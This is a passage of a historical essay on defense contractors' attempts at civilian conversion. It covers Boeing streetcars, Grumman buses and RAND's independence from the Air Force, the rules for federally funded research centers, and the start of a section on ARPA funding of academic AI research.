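Boeing left the streetcar business at the end of the decade anyway. Cities were buying fewer cars than it had expected, and the federal agency had stopped insisting on a standard design, so each order needed its own version. Military orders were also picking up. Streetcar production had never replaced much of the lost helicopter work. It provided at most 550 jobs, while employment at the Chinook plant had fallen from 13,000 during the Vietnam War to 4,300 by the mid-1970s.

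### Grumman's buses

Rohr Industries, which made housings for aircraft engines, did even worse with rail cars. In 1969 it won an order for 450 cars from San Francisco's regional rail system by bidding less than it expected them to cost, and it later sold 300 to Washington's new subway. It delivered the cars late, could not fix their faulty brakes and doors, and quit the business in 1976. Rohr had also bought a bus manufacturer, Flxible, and designed a new bus called the 870.

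Grumman, which built the Navy's F-14 fighter, bought the bus maker Flxible from Rohr in January 1978 because it expected fewer F-14 orders. New York began running Flxible's 870 bus in 1980. That December, the city withdrew all 637 of its new buses after four months because inspectors had found cracks in the undercarriages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *N.Y., L.A. sideline new buses to inspect cracks*. The city withheld the $46 million it still owed Grumman and said it would reconsider buying another 532 buses.

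TIME reported that New York leased 150 old buses from Washington and Chicago replaced 205 Flxibles with 100 old school buses. Grumman's repair crews welded more than 200 pounds of steel plates to each undercarriage, but the first repaired bus in New York cracked again in stress tests. Grumman had set aside $7 million for the repairs, far too little. Commercial Motor's *Hope for Flxible under General Automotive* puts Flxible's 1981 operating loss, largely caused by the New York buses, at $68.9 million. Grumman sold the company in August 1983 and spent several more years settling lawsuits with New York and Chicago.

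In February 1984 New York withdrew all 851 of its Model 870 buses for good. They had cost $92.2 million, of which the federal government had paid 80 percent. The head of the federal transit agency called the decision "precipitous, premature", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Official Calls NYCTA Bus Action Fiscally Irresponsible* (1984).

GAO's *New York City Transit Authority's Withdrawal of Its Grumman Flxible Buses* (1984) partly supports both sides. New York had generally inspected the buses as often as Grumman advised, so neglected inspections do not explain the trouble. The average 870 needed 1,129 hours of maintenance in 1982 and 1983 and was available 76 percent of the time, while a similar General Motors bus needed 930 hours and was available 84 percent of the time. But 35 of the 55 transit systems that answered GAO's questions were satisfied with the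 Grumman bus, and only New York had permanently withdrawn its buses over safety.

Grumman's bus is weaker evidence about conversion than Boeing's streetcar, because Grumman bought the design and did not use its own workforce to build it. Grumman's mistake was to trust tests that followed aerospace practice. Engineers had analyzed the bus by computer, tested a vehicle to destruction and driven one over a "torture track", but nobody had run it for long on potholed city streets.

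### What defense work had taught them

Boeing and Rohr tried to advance the state of the art, as a weapons designer would, but their customers mainly needed a vehicle that ran every day at a reasonable price. The government would have paid for most of the redesign under a cost-plus contract, but Boeing had to pay for much of it itself. Boeing also charged too much. In Cleveland's 1977 bidding, it asked for more than $750,000 for the car it was selling to Boston, and a competitor won with $645,000.

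General Electric (GE) ran into the same problem with a remote-controlled arm it had developed for the Navy. The arm let its operator feel the resistance of whatever it touched, which was more than the oil company Exxon needed for undersea maintenance. GE sold the technology to a small submarine company, which developed a simpler and cheaper version.

Weapons firms had little experience of selling because they dealt with a handful of officials and needed no dealers or advertising. Raytheon, a missile and radar maker, developed a microwave oven from its military radar but sold it mostly to hospitals and restaurants. It made a serious attempt to reach households only after 1965, when it bought Amana, a refrigerator company that knew how to sell to them. Inexperience in selling explains little about the streetcars and buses, however, because their buyers were also public agencies spending mostly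 federal money.

The government's accounting rules raised costs further. The Defense Department had more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors, and contractors hired tens of thousands of people to respond to them. A firm that made military and civilian goods in one plant risked adding this overhead to its civilian prices. Rockwell Collins, which made aircraft electronics for both markets, therefore shared research but kept production separate. If a firm based a civilian product on technology the department had paid for, it generally had to repay part of the development cost, and the department could sometimes give the firm's technical data to competitors.

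The skills of a contractor's staff were also hard to transfer to civilian work. Rockwell Collins could lend military engineers to civilian projects, but some might have needed training to pay attention to cost. The security clearance an engineer needs for secret work has no value in a bus factory, so a company that hoped for more secret contracts had a reason to keep its cleared staff available for them. The Ingalls shipyard in Mississippi took on oil-rig work in the late 1970s partly to keep its skilled workers together for future Navy ships.

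Finally, civilian ventures had to compete with military contracts for investment. In the 1980s defense spending rose sharply while federal transit subsidies fell by almost half. GE demanded unusually high returns from new projects and gave up its civilian experiments in aerospace. After the Cold War, General Dynamics chose to shrink and remain a defense company. It cut its planned research spending in half, intended to raise dividends and for a time tied executives' bonuses to its share price. This suggests, though only indirectly, that shareholders preferred cash from existing contracts to a risky new business. Many other contractors had too much debt to raise money for a new venture.

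These habits and incentives explain only part of the failure in transit. Pullman, Budd and General Motors, all established American manufacturers, also left the business. Allied Signal, an aerospace supplier, sold excellent electronic controls for rail cars and dominated the North American market for 15 years, yet it barely broke even. Its managers blamed the habit of putting performance ahead of cost and the unreliable demand for transit vehicles.

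### Conversion policy after the Cold War

When military budgets fell again around 1990, supporters of conversion pointed to 1945, when American industry had quickly returned to civilian production. Kenneth Adelman, a former arms-control official, and Norman Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, rejected the comparison in Foreign Affairs in 1992. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Call to Conversion* reports that they called the postwar change "reconversion", because the firms had gone back to products they made before the war. The car industry, for example, had stored its tools after Pearl Harbor and was building 1942 models again within weeks of the war's end. Lockheed and Martin Marietta had no comparable civilian business to return to in 1992.

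Augustine had a stake in the question, since his company was about to grow by merging with other contractors. But Goldman and Kapstein, in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, also concluded that attempts to convert individual plants had generally failed. They thought governments should help workers retrain and should maintain demand across the economy.

The Clinton administration began the Technology Reinvestment Project in early 1993 to develop technologies with both military and civilian uses. Congress had appropriated $927 million for such research that year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (1993). President Clinton called the project "Operation Restore Jobs" and presented it as a way to help defense companies adjust. But *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the officials who ran it mainly wanted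 the military to get commercial technology sooner and more cheaply. They doubted that contractors used to high overhead and cost-plus contracts could compete in civilian markets.

They therefore gave grants to teams, typically of defense and commercial firms. Each team had to pay at least half the cost and show that its technology could be commercially viable within five years. One team worked on a generator for hybrid engines, which would suit city buses and make tanks harder to detect by their heat.

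The Technology Reinvestment Project was funded from the defense budget, so its managers had to justify every award by its military value. GAO's *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995) described recent changes that put even more emphasis on military needs, and a new program replaced the project at the start of fiscal 1997. Many companies volunteered that the grants had only sped up investments they already planned, which makes the project's achievements hard to judge. The project was never a fair test of conversion to civilian work, because its designers had tried to avoid relying on conversion.

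### Suppliers that served both markets

In April 1995 Maryellen Kelley and Todd Watkins published a survey in Science that challenged the idea of a separate defense industry. According to MIT News' *Study finds defense contractors adjust readily to changes*, they wrote that the supposed barriers between military and civilian manufacturing were "actually quite rare".

Kelley and Watkins (1998) surveyed 973 plants in 21 industries that shape metal with precision tools and estimated, in *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?*, that almost half of all such plants did some defense work in 1990. Among those that did, the median plant sold only 15 percent of its output for defense, and about 80 percent sold more than half of their output to civilian customers. At Electroid, a New Jersey maker of industrial brakes and clutches, the same workers used the same machines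 for defense and civilian orders, putting parts for military, aerospace and nuclear customers in blue bins and everything else in tan ones.

The survey is good evidence that military work does not by itself make a company unfit for civilian markets. It is weaker evidence on whether a firm that depends on defense can leave its main customer, because most of the plants surveyed did not depend on defense. Electroid, for example, began military work only in 1981. Plants that sold at least 80 percent of their output for defense made about a third, by value, of the military goods in the survey. The survey also excluded tanks, ships and most electronics.

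Defense fell from as much as 60 percent of Sundstrand's work in 1985 to 25 percent five years later. The company made generators and other aircraft parts. Airliners need many of the same kinds of parts as military aircraft, so Sundstrand could change customers without learning a new business.

Some prime contractors also reduced their dependence on defense. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defense Conversion* reported in the 1990s that Rockwell, Hughes Aircraft and TRW had each brought military sales below 40 percent of their total, while Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman remained above 70 percent. Hughes launched the satellite television service DirecTV in 1994. This was a new kind of business for Hughes, but the company already made commercial satellites, often with the same engineers who worked on military ones, and General Motors owned it.

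GE's Re-Entry Division, which had developed missile heat shields, moved further from its original work. Between 1967 and 1980 it cut the Defense Department's share of its business from 100 to 50 percent, partly by making prefabricated houses. It returned to military work when defense spending rose under Reagan. A prime contractor could convert part of its business, but the well-documented successes had a large parent company, a familiar technology or a government customer.

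Conversion was hardest for a prime contractor that tried to move a whole division into a complete product it had never made, so the failures of the 1970s do not show that defense firms were inherently unable to serve civilian customers. Buying a civilian company was easier, but it did little for the people in the military plants. Raytheon built a large civilian business mostly by buying companies, yet it still dismissed 8,000 employees in the late 1960s, mainly from its defense plants. In 1990 GE got only about a sixth of its revenue from the government, but its aerospace business in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, shrank from 7,800 workers in 1986 to fewer than 3,000 in 1991, in an area with a total workforce of about 41,000.

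## How RAND left Douglas Aircraft and what independence it gained

RAND also began inside an aircraft company, but it had no factory to convert. Johnson writes in *A Litany of Horrors* that RAND's early managers at Douglas Aircraft limited its product to written reports and kept it out of laboratory research and manufacturing. It could therefore move into a new subject by hiring different people, though it took much longer to find different customers. The Air Force paid for nearly all of RAND's work for more than a decade, so its history shows how much independence an institution can have when its dependence share is close to 100 percent.

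### From Douglas to a nonprofit corporation

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on air power in peacetime. In October 1945 he met Donald Douglas, the president of Douglas Aircraft, and Franklin Collbohm, a Douglas engineer who had worked on the wartime bombing campaigns, to plan a research project. By March 1946 Project RAND was operating as a separate division of Douglas under a contract with the Army Air Forces, with $10 million meant to last several years. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) reports that RAND had more than 200 professionals within two years, in fields from aerodynamics to psychology.

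The unusually broad contract required RAND to study intercontinental air warfare and recommend the best techniques and equipment for it. According to RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), the founders also wanted RAND to choose its own subjects as far as possible. An ordinary development contract pays for a particular aircraft or radar, but this one paid for a staff, who could drop an unpromising question without losing their funding. The contract still rested on the assumptions that the country should prepare for intercontinental air warfare and that RAND's job was to help the Air Force do it well.

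However, Major General Curtis LeMay chose RAND's first assignment. He knew that the Navy had commissioned studies of satellites, and he gave RAND three weeks to write one for the Army Air Forces. RAND delivered its 324-page report two days before the Navy received its own.

Douglas wanted to sell aircraft to the Air Force while one of its divisions, RAND, was advising the Air Force on what to buy. By 1948 Douglas's managers had concluded that this apparent conflict of interest was hurting their chances of winning contracts. Rival manufacturers also had reason to dislike the arrangement, since any technical data they gave RAND would go to a division of a competitor. RAND's researchers felt increasingly out of place in a company organized around its products.

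RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation on 14 May 1948, and Douglas transferred the Air Force contract to it on 1 November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* says the two loans together provided $1 million in operating capital, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* gives $1 million for Ford's loan alone. Either way, RAND had some capital that the Air Force did not control, and it soon put up its own building in Santa Monica, California.

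After the separation, RAND no longer belonged to a company with aircraft to sell, but the Air Force was still almost its only customer.

### Freedom to choose methods

In the first half of 1949 the missile, electronics and aircraft departments took 62 percent of RAND's research budget. Mathematics, social science and economics took another 29 percent, a large share for an organization that advised pilots and engineers. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* recounts that RAND's leaders had to persuade LeMay that research on warfare required people from so many disciplines. After that, the researchers could largely settle questions of method among themselves. When they met in December 1946 to plan a general theory of military worth, the statistician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data on weapons and their effects. The mathematician Olaf Helmer preferred to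 study how people make decisions under uncertainty, and the group chose an approach closer to Helmer's.

Their first large study of strategic bombing showed how much freedom they had. Edwin Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union per dollar. The study recommended many cheap bombers of the kind used in the Second World War. The Air Force's pilots had hoped for an advanced new bomber, and most of the officers hated the study.

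They had good reason to reject it. The study assumed that the whole campaign would be a single strike, and it ignored how little nuclear material the country had for bombs. The advice shows that RAND could contradict its sponsor, but the sponsor wasn't necessarily wrong to ignore it. RAND reviewed its methods after this failure, and it turned to narrower problems after another broad study, on air defense, also disappointed.

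It is harder to tell who set the agenda. According to a RAND briefing in the Defense Science Board's papers, the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked its main offices for long-range problems that RAND might study. RAND had already begun or scheduled work on many of them. The briefing presented this as proof that RAND understood the Air Force's needs. It may also mean that RAND's researchers had learned to propose what the Air Force would want.

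Some of the pressure came from inside RAND. Carl Builder, who worked there for 27 years, wrote in the anniversary volume that people with radical ideas often had to face colleagues who felt threatened and a nervous management before they could argue with the Air Force. American Heritage's *Scientists War* argues that the researchers' isolation also produced a single "RAND way" of thinking about nuclear weapons. If so, their views would have converged without the Air Force having to forbid any.

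### The bomber-basing study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose new overseas bases for its bombers, which could not then reach the Soviet Union from the United States without refueling. Air Force planners assumed they would get enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first, so they expected a list of the sites from which such a strike would be most effective.

Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND asked instead how many bombers would be left if the Soviet Union struck first. Suppose the same budget could pay for either of two arrangements, with these invented results:

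| Bombers able to reach their targets | If the United States strikes first | If the Soviet Union strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases | 100 | 20 |
| Bases at home, with tanker aircraft | 70 | 50 |

A planner who looks only at the column for an American first strike will choose the overseas bases. But deterring an attack depends on how many bombers the other side expects to survive it, and in this example the bases at home leave more than twice as many. Even if every calculation is correct, a planner who uses the wrong column can choose the wrong bases. RAND's researchers called this the specification problem.

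The team's 1954 report recommended moving bombers farther back or to the United States and protecting critical facilities at the bases. Many Air Force officers disliked these recommendations, and the researchers made themselves unpopular by pressing them. Their argument eventually helped move American policy toward a force that could survive an attack and retaliate.

This study is the best-known evidence of RAND's independence. The researchers rejected the question they were given, and the Air Force kept paying them. But they accepted the Air Force's larger purpose of keeping a bomber force that could destroy the Soviet Union, and their plan required more reliance on long-range bombers and tankers. Hounshell warns that historians have given the study so much attention that it distorts their picture of RAND, since it was a tiny part of RAND's work.

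Other studies served the Air Force's interests more directly. In February 1954 Bruno Augenstein argued that hydrogen bombs would soon be light and powerful enough to make a long-range missile worthwhile even if it was not very accurate. His report influenced the committee that recommended building such missiles, and RAND's earlier research had helped the Air Force take charge of the program. Augenstein could write the report only because he had seen secret data on bombs that the United States had not yet tested. The government could withdraw this kind of access, which RAND needed as much as it needed money.

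### The dispute over work for McNamara

The Atlantic's *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers* reported in 1963 that Robert McNamara, defense secretary since 1961, admired RAND's methods and had given RAND researchers and supporters top posts in his department. Charles Hitch, who had headed RAND's economics department, became the Defense Department's comptroller. He and his colleagues used economic analysis to compare the services' programs and look for savings. The Air Force had paid to develop many of these methods, which McNamara's office could now use to challenge the Air Force's budget.

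RAND also took on work for McNamara's office, which made the Air Force doubt whose adviser RAND was. In 1962 Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to tighten control over RAND. Collbohm, now RAND's president, refused to compromise and said the only alternative was to close RAND immediately. Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, reported in April that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

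Golden had no reason to exaggerate RAND's strength to his own boss, so his memorandum is good evidence that the Air Force depended on RAND. RAND got nearly all its money from the Air Force, but the Air Force could not quickly assemble another staff that knew its plans and secrets as well. Collbohm's threat worked because Golden believed he would carry it out, even though doing so would have destroyed RAND.

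RAND was defending its freedom to decide how it worked and for whom, not a view that the Air Force should be smaller. According to Johnson, Collbohm was loyal to the Air Force and hostile to McNamara's analysts. Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the basing study and later worked in McNamara's Pentagon, replaced Collbohm as RAND's president in 1967. His appointment loosened RAND's ties to the Air Force but not to the Defense Department.

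### Vietnam and the Pentagon Papers

In Vietnam, RAND interviewed prisoners and defectors to find out why the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south, kept fighting. The researchers who began the project in 1964 found a committed and well-organized enemy. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, argued that American military operations, especially bombing, were damaging the guerrillas' morale. Officials who favored bombing welcomed his briefings.

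In a note accompanying a bibliography of these reports, RAND (1975) acknowledged that they had "totally different implications" for American operations. RAND brought in Konrad Kellen, who told an interviewer that he quickly found Gouré "extremely partisan" (quoted in *Saigon, 1965 with Malcolm Gladwell*). Kellen studied the interviews himself and concluded that the Viet Cong were unlikely to give up.

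Gouré may simply have believed his findings, and none of this shows that the Defense Department told him what to find. A sponsor can affect research without giving orders, by listening more to the analyst whose findings suit its plans. RAND corrected the problem by assigning a new analyst, but Gouré's optimistic version had already reached senior officials. The reports were also mostly about how well the war was going, not whether the United States should be fighting it.

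Some RAND analysts did ask that, but not in a RAND report. In October 1969 six of them, including Kellen and Daniel Ellsberg, published a letter calling for American troops to leave Vietnam within a year. They signed as individuals. RAND's managers allowed it and kept them on staff, which was generous for an organization that depended on defense contracts.

Ellsberg was also secretly copying the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of how the United States became involved in Vietnam. He had access to a copy that RAND kept in Santa Monica. After the New York Times began publishing it in June 1971, the Defense Department ordered the Air Force to take custody of the classified documents at RAND. Rowen had to resign, and Donald Rice, a federal budget official, succeeded him in 1972.

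The department's response showed how vulnerable RAND was, though it is weak evidence about whether RAND could criticize policy openly, since any sponsor would react to an unauthorized release of secrets. The Air Force had found it hard to withdraw RAND's money in 1962 because it needed the research, but in 1971 the government could take control of the documents without ending the contract. A nuclear strategist without access to classified plans would have had little to offer. The relationship survived, and in 1976 Project RAND became Project AIR FORCE, now one of the federally funded research centers that RAND runs under detailed federal rules.

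### The move into domestic policy

RAND had been looking for other money long before the leak. In 1952 the Ford Foundation expanded its loan so that RAND could diversify its research. Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's board from 1961 to 1967, describes a similar effort in his Columbia University oral history, *Frank Stanton*. He said the Air Force had funded RAND "almost exclusively" for many years, so he wanted a reserve fund for work that didn't interest the Air Force. He wanted to build it from a little extra in RAND's funding, which suggests that the Air Force would have paid for part of it.

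RAND could support a few projects from a reserve, but it needed other sponsors for a whole program. According to a summary of the historian David Jardini's research in the grant database Grantome, the trustees decided on 14 July 1966 to end RAND's exclusively military focus and enter social welfare research. Jardini's later book dates the decision to 1965. RAND quickly found public and private funding, helped by the federal government's growing interest in applying the Pentagon's methods of analysis to antipoverty programs.

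RAND's *Our History* describes the results. In 1969 RAND formed an institute with New York City, whose researchers studied crime, a nursing shortage and lead poisoning among children. The lead study prompted the city's Health Department to screen more children. RAND also enrolled thousands of families in a ten-year study of housing aid and found that cash vouchers cost less and worked better than building housing projects.

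RAND's largest civilian study, also an experiment, put 2,750 families on different health insurance plans to measure the effects of making patients pay part of the bill. Such payments could reduce costs without affecting most patients' health, but some care worsened for the sickest and poorest. RAND recommended that these patients pay little or nothing. This account comes from RAND and emphasizes its successes, but the housing and insurance studies had a lasting influence on policy.

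RAND could enter these fields because it sold methods, such as cost comparisons and controlled experiments, that worked for studying rents and doctors' bills as well as bombers. This change was much easier than Boeing's attempted move into streetcars. But many of the new customers were government agencies with their own goals. An agency that paid for research on housing aid would probably be more open to a finding favoring vouchers over housing projects than to an argument that it should stop subsidizing housing.

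Diversification therefore reduced RAND's dependence on the Air Force more than its dependence on government. Philanthropy Roundtable puts RAND's 2014 revenue at $270 million, about half of it from the Pentagon, and the Air Force provided only part of that half. If the Air Force had canceled its contract that year, RAND would have lost a major sponsor but could probably have stayed open, which Collbohm could not have said in 1962.

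## The rules that bind federally funded research centers

The conflict of interest that separated RAND from Douglas soon arose again in missile development. In 1954 the Air Force hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the engineering of its first long-range ballistic missiles. The company helped set the specifications and supervised the firms that built the parts, so it saw their designs. The Air Force barred it from making hardware for those missiles, but the company also wanted to manufacture, and in 1958 it merged with a maker of car and aircraft parts to form the firm later called TRW. Other contractors objected to showing their work to a likely competitor. A House committee recommended turning the company's advisory business into a nonprofit, and in 1960 the new Aerospace Corporation took over much of the work.

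Aerospace sold no missiles, but it depended on the Air Force as heavily as RAND had. In fiscal 1994, the Defense Department still supplied $363 million of Aerospace's $379 million in revenue, or about 96 percent, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995).

### Access in return for restrictions

Aerospace is now one of the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which all work under similar terms. The government gives a center much more access to its plans, its officials and companies' confidential data than an ordinary contractor gets. In return, the center agrees not to make a profit, manufacture products, compete for federal work or serve commercial clients. A defense center may help write the specifications for a satellite and then help judge the bids, and few companies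 would let it see their designs if it could bid against them the next year.

The rules grew up after the centers did. In November 1967 the chairman of a federal science council sent the agencies a list of criteria, which Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report by Congress's research service, sets out. A center had to:

- do research and development, or manage it, under the government's direction;
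- be a separate corporation or a separate unit of its parent organization;
- get at least 70 percent of its money from the federal government, usually from one agency;
- expect a relationship with that agency of about five years or more;
- work mostly in facilities that the government owned or paid for;
- have an average budget of at least $500,000 a year.

Under the 70 percent criterion, a center had to depend heavily on federal money to qualify. But the criteria mostly described organizations that already existed, and the Office of Technology Assessment points out that they also fitted some that were never FFRDCs. In practice, a center is an FFRDC because an agency has declared it one. A 1984 policy letter revised the criteria but kept the 70 percent figure. In 1990 the government wrote the main principles into its general purchasing rules, with emphasis on the need a center meets and the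 access it has.

Those rules require a written sponsoring agreement. Under *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the agreement or the agency's own policies must state the center's mission, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, and whether it may work for anyone else. An agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after a review. The reviewers must assess whether the agency still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has been effective, objective and careful with money.

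The agreement must also forbid the center from competing with private firms for federal contracts, except for the contract to run a center. The ban does not have to cover the parent organization or its other subsidiaries. In 2008, for example, Sandia National Laboratories, the nuclear weapons center that Bell once managed, could not bid against private firms. But the subsidiary that ran it belonged to Lockheed Martin, the country's largest weapons contractor.

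Sponsors have sometimes been stricter than the rule. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) describes how MITRE, a nonprofit that engineers military communications and other systems, proposed an affiliate for commercial work, but the Defense Department refused. MITRE's trustees then split off a corporation with its own board and officers, and barred subcontracts between the two so that they would not share employees or knowledge from defense projects.

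Finally, the sponsor approves the work. At most agencies, the sponsor first agrees to an annual research plan and then checks each project against the center's mission. Another agency can hire the center only with the sponsor's consent. The check can be loose when the mission is broad. Lincoln Laboratory, for example, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs, was supposed to "carry out a program of research and development pertinent to national defense".

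In 1995 the Defense Department asked the offices that sponsor its research centers to identify work that did not need a center's special relationship with the government. They identified about $43 million, or 4 percent of planned funding. That could mean they had assigned the work carefully, but they had an interest in finding little. When the department's inspector general had earlier surveyed 229 projects, about 30 percent of the officials who ordered the work said that ease and speed had influenced their choice of a center. Holding a competition for a contract can take months, while a center can often start at once.

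### The limits set by Congress

The government normally buys from the lowest bidder whose quality is acceptable. With an FFRDC, it pays for the best work it can get, and no competitor keeps the price down. Congress limits what the Defense Department can spend at its centers in a year, so officials have to decide which projects matter most. The Office of Technology Assessment explains this ceiling as a substitute for competition.

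The ceiling reduced the department's spending on its centers in the 1990s. Spending reached about $1.7 billion in fiscal 1990, measured in 1995 dollars, and fell by almost 26 percent over the next five years. Each year's appropriations law since 1993 has also barred the department from creating new centers. Other agencies can still create them, and the Department of Homeland Security has done so.

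The ban does not cover a similar kind of institution, the university affiliated research center (UARC). Gallo counts 15 of them, all with military sponsors. Like an FFRDC, a UARC has a long-term relationship with its sponsor. It usually gets more than $6 million a year from that sponsor without having to compete for it. A UARC must belong to a university and include education in its mission, but it has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for other contracts. The sponsoring service or agency oversees it, while a defense FFRDC needs its primary sponsor's approval for every project. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was an FFRDC until the mid-1970s and later became a UARC.

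Congress also sets an annual cap on the staff years that the Defense Department can buy from its FFRDCs, and the department divides the total among the ten centers. One staff year is a year's work by one member of the technical staff. GAO's *Federal Research* (2008) reports that the cap had stayed steady since the early 1990s while the defense budget had grown by about 40 percent. Officials said they had to turn away or postpone suitable work. Ten years later, officials told GAO that the cap "significantly constrains" their use of the centers and that demand far exceeded it.

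These officials wanted more of the centers' time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the same complaint would hardly have lasted a decade if the cap hadn't limited the centers' work. The cap does not count work for other agencies, which is a large gap. MITRE's main defense center took in $47.3 million from such work in fiscal 2001 and $163.7 million in 2005. The cap may have encouraged that growth, though new spending on homeland security probably explains some of it.

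### What the centers do now

In fiscal 2024 the government paid for more than $31 billion of research and development at FFRDCs. Gallo puts that at 17 percent of all federally funded research and development, up from 5 percent in 1953. Twelve agencies sponsor the 41 centers. The Department of Energy's 16 centers, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories, account for about two-thirds of the money. The Defense Department's ten centers spent about $4.8 billion.

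| Type of defense center | Centers | Federally funded research and development, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems engineering (Aerospace, MITRE) | 2 | $2.7 billion |
| Laboratories (Lincoln and two others) | 3 | $1.6 billion |
| Studies and analysis (RAND's three centers and two others) | 5 | $0.5 billion |

The best-known arguments about the independence of federally funded research centers concern studies of strategy, but most of the centers' money pays for engineering. RAND's three defense centers together spent only $157 million.

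The centers' research has also become more practical. Basic research, which has no particular application in view, fell from 38 percent of their federally funded work in fiscal 2007 to 21 percent in 2024, while applied research rose from 25 to 40 percent. Development, which accounts for the rest, barely changed. Pressure from sponsors for results they could use soon could explain the shift. But because the figures combine all the centers, so could an agency expanding an applied laboratory while research elsewhere stayed the same. Total spending also grew, so the amount of basic research fell proportionally less than its share did, if it fell at all.

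### Mission creep and renewal without competition

Critics in Congress and industry complain of "mission creep", in which a center moves into new fields or takes on new clients. They argue that the center then gets work that private firms could do, without having to compete for it. The Department of Energy's science office looks closely at any laboratory whose outside work would exceed 20 percent of its operating budget.

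To a center, mission creep can look like the diversification that made RAND less dependent on the Air Force. The Defense Department itself encouraged its centers to find outside work in the early 1970s, when its research budget was falling. A 1976 department report found that centers that had not done so suffered from low morale and inefficiency as they shrank. GAO's *Federally Funded Research Centers* (2014) examined 30 centers and found that about $15 billion of their nearly $84 billion in funding over five years came from outside their sponsoring agencies. Much of that $15 billion could still be government money, as outside funding was at RAND.

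Renewal is close to automatic. In their most recent reviews, the agencies recommended keeping the center in all 30 cases. Of the four agencies GAO examined in 2008, only the Defense Department consistently awarded these contracts without competition, which the law allows. GAO's 1996 audit found the department's reviews extensive, but none included a formal survey of what private firms could offer.

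Competition has probably changed less than its supporters hoped. Congress pushed the Department of Energy to open its laboratory contracts to competition, and by 2008 the department had done so for 13 of its 16 centers. The existing contractor won alone in two cases and as part of a new group in eight, and a completely different contractor took over the other three. The department said in 2009 that the new contractors had mostly performed no better than the old ones. Each competition took about 18 months of staff time, and a bid cost a contractor $3 million to $5 million.

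The Defense Department has closed or released many centers. By 1995 more than 60 had lost FFRDC status, though most survived in another form. The ban on new centers probably makes the department more reluctant to close or release one now, because it could not create a replacement.

### Objectivity and loyalty

The case for this security is that it lets a center give unwelcome advice. Its staff do not have to win a new contract every year, and they own no shares in a company that will profit from their advice. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that a civil servant or military officer may find it hard to criticize equipment that his boss ordered. An outside center, preferably some distance from Washington, is less exposed to that pressure.

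The case against this arrangement is that a center with one main customer will learn what that customer likes. The customer also approves the center's projects, decides whether to renew its agreement and judges whether it has been objective. Many of the annual reviews rely on surveys of the officials who use the center, so a center could score very well by telling those officials what they want to hear.

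GAO's audits mostly deal with a different danger, that someone at the center will favor a company. In 1996 GAO found that the Defense Department gave little general guidance on protecting objectivity and left the details to each sponsor. The Center for Naval Analyses required annual conflict-of-interest statements from every employee, while MITRE's agreement contained only a general promise to avoid conflicts. The 141 trustees who served on the centers' boards in fiscal 1993 had ties to 447 private firms, and 51 of those ties were to organizations among the 100 largest defense contractors. At nine of ten centers, the government's contracting officer did not personally know the trustees' affiliations.

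These ties do not prove that any trustee changed a report. The department tightened its policy in 2007, after the president of one center resigned over a perceived conflict of interest. Staff who can influence findings must now disclose their financial interests every year. In 2019, GAO found that all five defense study centers had policies that complied with the rules.

No comparable rule protects a center from its sponsor. The Army's Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins ran, had a troubled relationship with the Army from the start, because many of its researchers wanted to study every aspect of war while the Army mainly wanted help with supply and logistics. In 1961 the Army pressed the university to remove the office's director, Ellis Johnson. The university refused, and the two agreed to end the contract. The staff moved to a new nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation,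 or RAC, which one senior researcher joked stood for "Relax and Cooperate". It kept their salaries the same and took over the research program and the leases.

Frank Collbohm's threat to close RAND worked the next year because the Air Force could not replace his staff. The Army had found a way to lose Johnson but keep nearly all of his staff. Long-term funding protected the researchers' jobs in both cases, but nothing protected Johnson, who decided what his office would study. This happened before the 1967 criteria, but nothing in the later rules would clearly have prevented it, since a sponsor can still decline to renew an agreement.

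Renewal has been nearly certain since then, which could mean that centers are safe enough to contradict their sponsors or that they have learned not to. Finding out which would require comparing their advice with that of equally well-informed analysts who did not depend on the sponsor, and GAO's audits did not try to do that. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a successful center is committed to its sponsor's "objectives (not always the policies)". Under that standard, Aerospace can tell the Air Force that it has chosen the wrong satellite, but has little reason to ask whether the Air Force needs so many satellites.

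## Mission relevance and the academic AI laboratories

The sponsor of a federally funded research center approves the center's projects, at least in principle. In the 1960s the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave universities much more freedom. It paid for most of the country's research on artificial intelligence (AI), and for about a decade it largely let the researchers decide what to work on. Congress and the agency's managers then began to insist on mission relevance, a stated relation between the research and a military function. By the mid-1980s the agency, by then called DARPA, was paying universities and defense contractors to develop a self-driving vehicle for the Army.

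### Licklider's office

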